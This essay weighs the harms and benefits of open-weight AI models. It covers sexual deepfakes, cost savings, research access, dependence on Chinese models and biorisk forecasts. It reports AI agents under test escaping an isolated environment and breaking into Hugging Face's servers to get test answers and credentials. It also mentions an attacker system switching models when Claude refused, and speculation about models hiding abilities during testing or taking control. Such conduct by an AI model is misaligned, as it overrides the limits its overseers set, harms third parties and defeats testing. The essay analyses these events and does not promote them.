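Keeping weights private doesn't prevent this harm if the company allows it. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began using the image editor in Grok, a closed model, to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 such images an hour, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The second estimate averages more than 11,000 an hour, above the first one's peak, so the two must have been counted differently. Even at 7,751 an hour, Grok would have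 taken just over three hours to match the 4chan collection.

"Sexualised" is a broader category than the IWF's, which includes only images that are illegal in Britain, so we can't conclude from these numbers that Grok made more child abuse imagery in 11 days than open models did in a year. The numbers do show that a closed service with a huge audience can cause this harm very quickly.

Kamachee and colleagues describe several releases that help to separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer's other choices.

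| Model | Access | Developer's safeguards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Closed | Filtered training data, requests and outputs | Some sexual images, but no known large-scale use against individuals |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, August 2022 | Open | Weakly filtered training data and a removable output filter | 37,075 sexual models on Civitai |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x, November 2022 | Open | Adult content filtered out of the training data | 186 sexual models on Civitai |
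| Grok's image editor, December 2025 | Closed | Insufficient controls | Thousands of sexualised images an hour |

The contrast between the two Stable Diffusion versions exaggerates the effect of filtering the training data, because few people used version 2 for anything. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report work out to about 76,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 and 930 based on version 2. Sexual models made up about a third of the total for version 1 and a sixth for version 2. Filtering probably made version 2 less useful for making sexual images, and that may be one reason people abandoned it. But anyone who wanted such images could stay with version 1, so the effect on total harm may have been small. Filtering can also fail. Alibaba said that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the leading model for sexual deepfake videos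 on 4chan.

xAI could at least restrict Grok's editor for every user at once, while Stability AI had no way to do this with Stable Diffusion 1. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found an archive where 63% of the sexual models had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available.

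### How much would remain without open weights?

Of the 4chan items that the detector could attribute, about 64% came from the four model families with published weights. If those weights had never been public and nobody had switched to another tool, about 36% of the items would remain. If people had made half of the missing items with closed services instead, about 68% would remain, and if they had made all of them that way, the total would be unchanged. The share from open models is also uncertain, because the other 36% may include less common open models.

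The rate of switching probably varies a lot between offenders. People who ban Grok from their forums for fear of the police would be reluctant to move to it. A teenager who wants a sexual picture of a classmate will probably use whatever is easiest, and in January 2026 that could have been Grok. Many undressing apps are built on adapted open models, according to Kamachee and colleagues. So these apps would have been harder to create without open weights, even though their customers never download a model.

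People made sexual fakes with Photoshop and face-swapping software before any of these models existed, but this took skill. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the harms, describes the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could then misuse them.

I guess that well under half of the realistic AI imagery of child sexual abuse would exist if no developer had published weights. I am much less sure about AI sexual images of adults. Perhaps anywhere from a third to nearly all of them would still exist, depending mostly on whether at least one popular closed service allowed them. No study has measured either share.

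This is an estimate of what openness has caused, and a ban today would achieve less because the old models would remain. Kamachee and colleagues argue that care over new releases is still worthwhile, though some people consider it pointless, partly because many offenders are minors who may give up if the tools are hard to find. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is reasonable for casual users but weak for organised offenders. A better reason for care is that new models add abilities. The image models of 2022 could not produce the realistic videos that the IWF began finding in large numbers in 2025.

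### Why the American government advised against restrictions

The White House order of October 2023 asked for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA accepted that people were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. It still advised against restricting weights at that time because it found too little evidence about the added risks of open models. It recommended that the government collect evidence and stay ready to act if the risks grew.

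The order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion XL, one of the models people most often use for sexual deepfakes, has about 3.5 billion. A restriction based on that definition would not have applied to it, so NTIA's advice against restrictions does not mean NTIA judged the harm from image models to be small.

Since then, governments have mostly targeted the images and the models built specifically to make them. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and in May signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain has made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, according to Free Press Journal. These laws leave general-purpose image models legal. Police can use the laws to prosecute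 people who run sites or share adapted models, but may never find someone working alone and offline.

### Adding up incidents with one victim

Each of these incidents harms few people. A fake image of one student may devastate that student and affect nobody else. But if 50,000 people a year each suffered harm equivalent to losing $10,000 (both numbers are invented), the total would be $500 million, as much as a very costly cyberattack. The harm would be spread over thousands of schools and workplaces, so it would not appear in the news as a single event.

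Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news reports, so uneven news coverage distorts their counts. Suppose journalists cover half of all major hacks but only one in 1,000 cases in which a private person appears in a sexual deepfake. A year with 100 hacks and 50,000 deepfake cases would then produce 50 entries of each kind. Anyone who counted entries would conclude that the two problems were equally common.

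Cui and colleagues give several reasons why cases involving private individuals go unseen. Images of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads, while images of other people rarely left the thread where someone first posted them. Victims may not know the images exist, and those who do may stay silent to protect their privacy. Even official reporting channels probably miss most cases. If 1% of the roughly four million people aged 13 to 17 in Britain had been the subject of a fake sexual image, that would be 40,000 people, about 100 times the number of reports Report Remove received in 2025.

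Database entries also give little indication of an incident's size, since the South Korean wave could be one entry and so could a single picture of a singer. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has made such an image of them would give a better total, and researchers could estimate the share from open models by running detectors on samples of images. They would need both to calculate how much of the harm is attributable to open weights.

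Fraud and non-sexual harassment also harm many people one at a time, but the text of a scam email seldom reveals which model wrote it. Until a study can identify the models, national fraud losses can't be counted as harm from open-weight models.

### Whether to judge image and language models together

An assessment of whether open-weight models as a whole have done more harm than good has to include image and video models. They benefit artists, designers and others, but they also account for the best-documented harm. That harm is a poor argument against releasing Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which people use mainly for text and code. A limit on large language models would do almost nothing for victims of abuse imagery made with Stable Diffusion, a far smaller image model. The distinction between image and text models may become harder to maintain, since the IWF reports that single applications now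 combine abilities that used to require separate tools.

Image models are more informative about what people do with weights after a release than about how many people want to cause harm. Users switched off filters, shared adapted versions and restored models that hosting sites had removed. Some of this has already happened with language models. For example, altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its launch. But many people apparently want sexual images of someone they know, while very few want to start an epidemic, so the rapid misuse of image models is weak evidence about how soon anyone would misuse an open model that was good at biology.

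## Evidence of benefits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production servers and obtained credentials and some internal data. The agents ran on two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work, according to OpenAI. To measure the models' full hacking ability, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public services.

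### When hosted models refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the agents' encrypted code, according to a technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

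The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. An investigator has to submit the same commands the attacker used, so a filter that checks only the text has trouble distinguishing the investigator from the attacker. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to analyse the logs.

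The case is much weaker evidence that defenders in general need open weights. A closed model with vetted access might have worked as well. Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's programme for trusted users, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. This may spare it such refusals next time, but it would still have to send any credentials in the logs to an outside company. In July, that could have been the company whose models had broken in. Hugging Face also had computing power and specialists that a small manufacturer would lack. Its comparison with the usual analysis time is an estimate, since nobody reports analysing the same logs without a model. It is also unclear how much damage the faster analysis prevented.

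Others have drawn larger conclusions from the case. Nvidia called open models essential for cybersecurity. Staying with the filtered models would probably only have slowed the investigation, so Help Net Security went too far in writing that effective defence would have been impossible without leaving them. Hugging Face gains more than most companies from the popularity of open models, yet it said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

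### What customers save, and what they could save

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by moving all their work to it. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00.

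Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to open-weight models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement model. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimated $35.1 billion market for access to language models in 2025.

The $24.8 billion is a potential saving, much larger than what customers were already saving by using open models. To estimate the actual saving, Nagle and Yue calculated what would happen if every user of an open model switched to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Total spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market, so the potential saving is at least 20 times the actual one. The actual saving was small because open models handled only about a fifth of the tokens, and many open models had fairly cheap closed rivals, such as Google's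 Flash Lite models. Because these rivals exist, customers could also capture part of the $24.8 billion by switching from an expensive closed model to a cheap closed one.

The larger figure also assumes that a model with a higher score and a lower price is the better choice. Customers may have good reasons to stay with a closed model that scores lower. They may have spent months adapting their software to it, or want a large supplier they can sue. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their estimate as the value customers implicitly place on such factors. If those factors are real advantages, much of the $24.8 billion isn't a real saving.

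Extrapolating from OpenRouter to the whole market adds more uncertainty, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of it. The smaller figure could be too low, since the data leave out companies that fine-tune open models or run them on their own machines. Neither figure includes image models, or new products that other developers build using what they learn from open models.

Even a real saving for customers is not all a gain to society, because if a company pays OpenAI $1,820 less, OpenAI loses $1,820 in revenue. Society gains if the replacement uses less computing power, or if the lower price lets people do useful work they would otherwise have skipped. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. But the paper compared companies hosting the same model, so some of that extra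 use is probably customers switching hosts.

### Growing use, and what it does to prices

Open models have become much more popular since those studies. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). At Vercel, another company that gives developers access to many models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Actual savings in 2026 are therefore probably well above the 2025 estimate.

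The same models accounted for only 8.6% of spending at Vercel in July. Neither share measures value, because a token used for idle chat counts as much as one used to repair a bank's software, and the share of spending understates the value of cheap models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, suggests that customers tend to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work.

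Vercel's average price per token fell by 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models. It would have stayed about the same with June's mix of models. Some of the cheaper models were closed, including GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest in the GPT-5 family. The average cost of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level because most of the added work went to that model.

Open models are not always cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running one standard set of tests on several models.

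| Model | Access | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |

Kimi K3 was expensive partly because it produced about 130 million tokens on these tests, roughly twice the median. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured ability, but they compared prices per token across the whole market in 2025. Taboga compared the cost of finishing the work with six leading models in 2026, which is more useful to a customer choosing between those six.

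Openness lowers prices by making companies that host the same model compete for customers, which seldom happens with closed models. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3. Only Anthropic, Amazon and Google offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Anthropic could license its models to hosts that compete on price, but it has little reason to.

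Open models might also hold down the prices of closed ones. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they do this even when nobody switches, because customers could leave if prices rose too far. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody can observe what closed models would have cost without open rivals.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the clearest change in the price trend between 2020 and 2026 came in May 2024. DeepSeek released its very cheap V2 model at about that time. But OpenAI also launched GPT-4o that month, at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so we can't tell from the timing which company started the price war. Du's most striking figure, a 600-fold fall in the price of a token, comes from comparing two closed models, GPT-3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

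Open-weight models seem to put little limit, if any, on the prices of the most capable closed models. Du found no steady decline in the prices of flagship models. In July 2026, Anthropic's tokens at Vercel cost 4.4 times the average for other companies' tokens, yet Anthropic still received 65% of the spending.

Some estimates of the benefit rest on an analogy with open-source software. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the economic impact of open-weight models are limited, and cite research suggesting that open-source software could contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. That figure is a poor guide to the benefit from models, because running another copy of a small program costs almost nothing, while a large model needs expensive computing power every time someone uses it.

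### Savings that need the weights

Most of the customers in these studies never downloaded any model weights. Vercel's open-weight figures include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serving their own models, which works much like a closed service for the customer. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and charged the same prices, those customers would have saved the same amount. But DeepSeek might have charged more without competition from other hosts, so openness probably accounts for some of the savings, though no study shows how much.

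Customisation depends more directly on the weights. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, trained its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Uren, Airbnb told congressional investigators that open models offered it full flexibility and closed ones only limited flexibility. Closed developers can sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what customers may change and how long the result stays available. Without open weights, a company like Anysphere would have to negotiate with a closed developer that might see it as a competitor, or pay to train a model from scratch. Nagle and Yue's calculation leaves out this benefit because they excluded fine-tuned models.

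### Research that needs the weights

Whether a study needs weights depends on what the researchers do to the model. AISI's hacking tests and the biology trials with novices only involved giving a model tasks or questions, which a closed service allows. Weights still make such work easier to repeat, because the developer can't change or withdraw a copy that researchers have downloaded.

Researchers need weights to study or alter a model's internal calculations. The strings of characters that made GPT-4 and Claude obey harmful requests came from work that required the internal numbers of open models. Anthropic's researchers needed GLM-5.3's weights to show that they could remove the model's refusals.

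Published weights are not enough to answer some questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data makes a model safer. They had to control that data, so they trained their own models. Kimi K3's weights would not have let them filter the data Moonshot had used. A release that included training data and code would have helped them more.

These examples suggest that much of the research value comes from fairly small models. The filtering study and the early work on strings both used models far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few university laboratories can afford to run K3, let alone retrain it. So research is a stronger argument for publishing small models than for publishing the largest ones, which add more to the risk of serious hacking.

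But findings from small models, such as the one on filtering, may not hold for large models, and researchers outside the big companies can check only if someone gives them access to one. Some of the value of studying large open models is also circular, since learning how easily people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards is useful mainly because Z.ai published the weights.

Closed developers can give outside researchers special access instead of releasing model weights. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, on an independent assessment of how its models behaved during the July breach. But under such arrangements the company chooses the researchers and can limit what they examine, which matters most when the research might embarrass it.

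### Privacy, suppliers and power

Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because it could use the model without the attackers' data or the stolen credentials leaving its own systems. A hospital with patient records or a law firm with confidential files may want the same protection. Only people who run a model on machines they control get this protection in full. Customers who use DeepSeek through OpenRouter still send their data to another company.

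Economists could estimate the value of privacy and control from what people pay to run open models themselves. If a clinic spends $15,000 a month to run an open model when a hosted service of the same quality would cost $5,000, it must value privacy and control at $10,000 a month or more. With enough such cases, researchers could put a lower bound on the total benefit, but private use seldom appears in public data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes a significant share of the growth in adoption to cost and performance. The organisation promotes openness, so it has no obvious reason to understate the role of privacy.

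Open-weight models make users less dependent on suppliers. In June 2026, export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. Its use at Vercel returned to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams then using it had not used it before, so many earlier customers had presumably switched to something else. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would not have lost access.

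The interruption may not have disrupted those customers much, since they could have switched to another closed model by changing one line of code at Vercel. Independence from a provider matters more to a company that must retest a medical device or rewrite its software each time it changes models. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops publishing weights, but the benefit shrinks as the model falls further behind newer ones each month.

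Supporters also hope that open weights will keep a few companies from controlling AI. Du measured concentration with an index that adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% over that time, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%. DeepSeek's gain was less than half of OpenAI's loss, so closed rivals may have done as much as open ones to reduce concentration.

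Spending has spread less, with the four largest frontier developers still taking 89% of it at Vercel in July 2026. Taboga argues that open models move profits around the industry rather than eliminating them, because customers still need computing power, reliable service and products that use the model. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand. Publishing weights lets many people use a powerful model, but only companies that can afford it can train the next one.

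Dispersal of power is also hard to count as a pure benefit, because it lets criminal groups, as well as small countries and newspapers, use AI without permission from an American company. How beneficial this is depends on whether someone worries more about abuse by a few powerful organisations or by many weak ones, and the market data can't show which worry should weigh more.

### Dependence on Chinese models

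In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House argued that open-weight models were creating a new kind of dependence. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) followed a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese models. Investigators requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash and held briefings with the companies and government agencies.

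The investigation supports the economic studies on why companies adopt open-weight models. The chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model could match their price and performance. Uren reports that the American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. These findings are more persuasive because they come from critics, although three companies selected by the committees can't represent the whole economy.

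The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs say that Chinese developers are taking heavy losses with state support, that some licences now require large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

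If subsidies explain the low prices, today's savings may not last. But a Chinese developer can't raise the price of a model that American companies already host, as long as its licence lets them keep using it. The developer could keep its next model closed, and customers would then have to pay for it or accept an older one. They would still depend on the developer, but less than if they used a closed Chinese service, which could be cut off suddenly.

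The comparison with Huawei fits some users better than others. A company that rents DeepSeek through a gateway can replace it easily. Anysphere would have more work because it built its own model on top of Kimi. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought the company in August, so Anysphere may also have commercial reasons to switch.

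The chairs also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system could have hidden problems. DoorDash told investigators that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with models from any country. A warning about undetected flaws deserves some weight when the model controls a power station, but it isn't evidence that companies have already suffered harm.

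The chairs also say that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on capabilities they extracted from American models, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. If so, some of what customers save comes at the expense of the companies that paid for the original research. Those companies might then invest less, leaving open models with less to copy. There is no obvious sign of this in Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending so far, and competition from open models may also push them to improve faster.

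The chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, but they also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They object mainly to who makes the models. Replacing Kimi with an equally capable American model would reduce the dependence they describe but leave the risk of criminal misuse about the same.

### Holding benefits and harms to one standard

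The $24.8 billion estimate and the laboratory hacking tests both concern what people could do with open models. Someone who dismisses GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox because no criminal is known to have used them should also dismiss savings that no customer has made. They would then compare reported attacks and abuse with the estimate of actual savings, which is $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025.

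Legitimate use is better documented than hacking, partly because hackers try to hide and most businesses don't. Vercel can count the tokens, and companies such as Airbnb describe what they do with the models, while investigators often learn about attackers only when the attackers leave files exposed.

It is harder to show that either the benefit or the harm required open weights. Most of the measured savings came through hosted services, as did most of the attacks in which investigators could establish how the hackers accessed a model. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused, and CyberCartel's system turned to Kimi when Claude refused. But Hugging Face might have obtained vetted access to a closed model, and CyberCartel might have managed with Grok or its older code. Anysphere's custom model is a clearer case of a benefit that required open weights, because the company needed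 weights to build on.

The evidence for benefits is somewhat stronger than the evidence for harm from hacking, because at least one study has estimated the actual savings compared with a closed alternative, and no comparable estimate exists for the damage from attacks. The evidence on sexual imagery is stronger than either. Offenders say they choose downloadable models to avoid being traced, and researchers have attributed large numbers of images to those models. Nobody has expressed that harm in dollars, but that doesn't mean it is smaller than the savings.

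There is no record of actual harm in biology to compare with the savings. Saving a billion dollars on coding and customer service does not make a pandemic less likely, and whether it could justify the risk depends on a probability that none of these studies estimates.

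## Estimates of expected loss, and what an incident does to them

A pandemic started with help from an open-weight model could cost more than open models save their users in a century. A few researchers have tried to estimate how likely that is, but they rely mostly on judgement because no AI-assisted pandemic has happened.

### One hundred thousand expected deaths a year

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It was most worried about biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, estimated that releasing the weights of models that could give this much help would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. His estimate is relative to a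 world where nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards.

Greenblatt thinks open weights would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid, with about 30 million deaths, by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. In nearly every year this added risk would cause no deaths, but in a very rare year it would cause millions.

A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, not 100,000. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of Covid's size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Otherwise the remaining 70,000 expected deaths have to come from something else, such as an extra 0.035% chance of a pandemic that kills 200 million people. Greenblatt does say that much of the risk lies in rare, extreme outcomes, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire copycats, as mass shootings do. But the post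 doesn't show the calculation, so readers can't tell how much of the total comes from each.

The estimate also applies only to open models that significantly help amateurs, and it isn't clear that any do. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026) that the open-weight models her team tested were nearly as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that it's hard to test how much a model helps with all the steps together. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, August 2026), she said AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure but thinks there is only a 50% chance that today's best open model significantly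 helps amateurs should expect 50,000 deaths a year from it.

One reader of the post thought 0.1% was too low. Another objected that terrorists already have many easier ways of killing large numbers of people and hardly ever use them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. We can't refute this from the historical record, because even if the chance of a deliberate pandemic had been 1% in each of the past 25 years, there would still have been a 78% chance of seeing none.

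Attacks by biologists are rare, which suggests that few people want to start an epidemic. This is much weaker evidence about whether a lack of skill stops those who do. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that would-be attackers need tacit knowledge, practical know-how that they can't get from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. He is a good example of a determined amateur succeeding, but keeping cells and viruses alive may be harder to learn alone than chemistry.

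A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Greenblatt's post compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. That share would be about 2.4 million people today, so an extra 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%. This makes the estimate look less outlandish, since it doesn't require open models to become the main cause of pandemics.

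### Why Greenblatt still leaned towards release

Greenblatt put the cost of each death at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which gives a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that loss, open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they were closed, and he doubted that they do. The economic studies support this doubt, since even the potential saving for customers in 2025, $24.8 billion, was about a quarter of the $100 billion lower estimate. On these costs and benefits alone, he judged that release would be harmful.

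He nevertheless thought it was probably beneficial overall, because open weights let researchers outside the big companies do work that might help prevent AI systems from taking control from humans. He puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and it could kill most people or everyone. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

A tiny reduction in takeover risk would be enough to justify the deaths. 100,000 deaths are 0.00125% of eight billion people, so if a year of open release lowered the chance of everyone dying from 30% to 29.99875%, the expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost.

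No study could detect a change that small, so Greenblatt has to argue from general considerations that open weights reduce the risk at all. If they raised it by the same 0.00125 percentage points, the expected toll would be 200,000 deaths instead of zero. He acknowledges that this could happen if open models help outsiders make AI more capable. Commenters also suggested that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, get released and then spread copies of itself, or that a country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, might retrain one. The required reduction also grows with time because nobody can recall the weights. Ten years at the same death rate would require a reduction of 0.0125 percentage points.

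Most of the benefit to research may also come from models that aren't the dangerous ones. One commenter found little safety research that used the full DeepSeek V3 or R1. Researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt answered that some used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and that he expected researchers to move to larger ones. If the commenter is right, developers could keep their largest models closed and still preserve most of the safety benefit by publishing small ones.

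Greenblatt did not campaign for release. He described it as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and said a company that decided on its own to impose this on everyone would be acting aggressively. He advised people worried about takeover to leave the issue alone, at least until models met certain conditions. He also thought developers could greatly reduce the expected deaths. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would bring his estimate down to between 33,000 and 50,000 deaths. Better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability. Neither measure would hinder safety research much, so a developer that skips the filtering can't use Greenblatt's argument to defend the extra deaths.

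### A more detailed model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows the calculation that Greenblatt's post leaves out. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model starts with the number of people at each level of scientific training. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths, and by the number of deaths if it does.

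Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without new AI help. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimates that the chance would rise to 1.0%. The number of people able to make a virus would rise 11-fold, but the risk would rise only sevenfold, partly because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists are. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI or other tools also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would rise by about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000.

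Righetti's estimated increase of 12,000 is much closer to Greenblatt's 100,000 than it seems, because Righetti's headline figures are medians from thousands of simulations, and an expected loss should be an average. The average is much higher than the median when a few outcomes are extremely high. If nine equally plausible assumptions imply 10,000 deaths a year and the tenth implies 500,000, the median is 10,000 and the average is 59,000. Righetti's median with AI help is 14,000, in a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Assuming a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities this skewed, the average would be around 80,000, or some 70,000 more than without the AI help.

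The two estimates still measure slightly different things. Greenblatt counts deaths caused by open release, while Righetti counts deaths caused by any AI that helps attackers, open or closed, assuming no further protections. If attackers could get the same help by tricking a closed model, some of the deaths Righetti counts would happen even without open weights.

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median forecast was that the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had first read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some of their ranges didn't overlap. The group's uncertainty covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

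### What larger panels expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on the subject, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

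Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters and 47 experts, taken after o3 had passed the test. Their median forecast was 0.3% again, rather than the 1.5% that the first group's answers would suggest. The panel was different, and its definition also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but the test result evidently didn't make forecasters five times as worried. The first group may have imagined that any model with such a score would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 was.

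These forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the main tasks in the laboratory trial, but only about 5% did. After learning this, 26 of the 65 who answered a second time lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that newer models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would be 0.7%. So they think a fivefold gain in skill would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs the motive, the materials and a virus that spreads.

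Forecasts varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the panel's first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Expertise in biology did not help much with predicting the trial. Virologists expected 40% of the people with models to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16%. That is a reason to give the superforecasters somewhat more weight, though one trial is a small test of anyone's judgement about pandemics. Superforecasters have also tended to be less alarmed than specialists. In a 2022 tournament they generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

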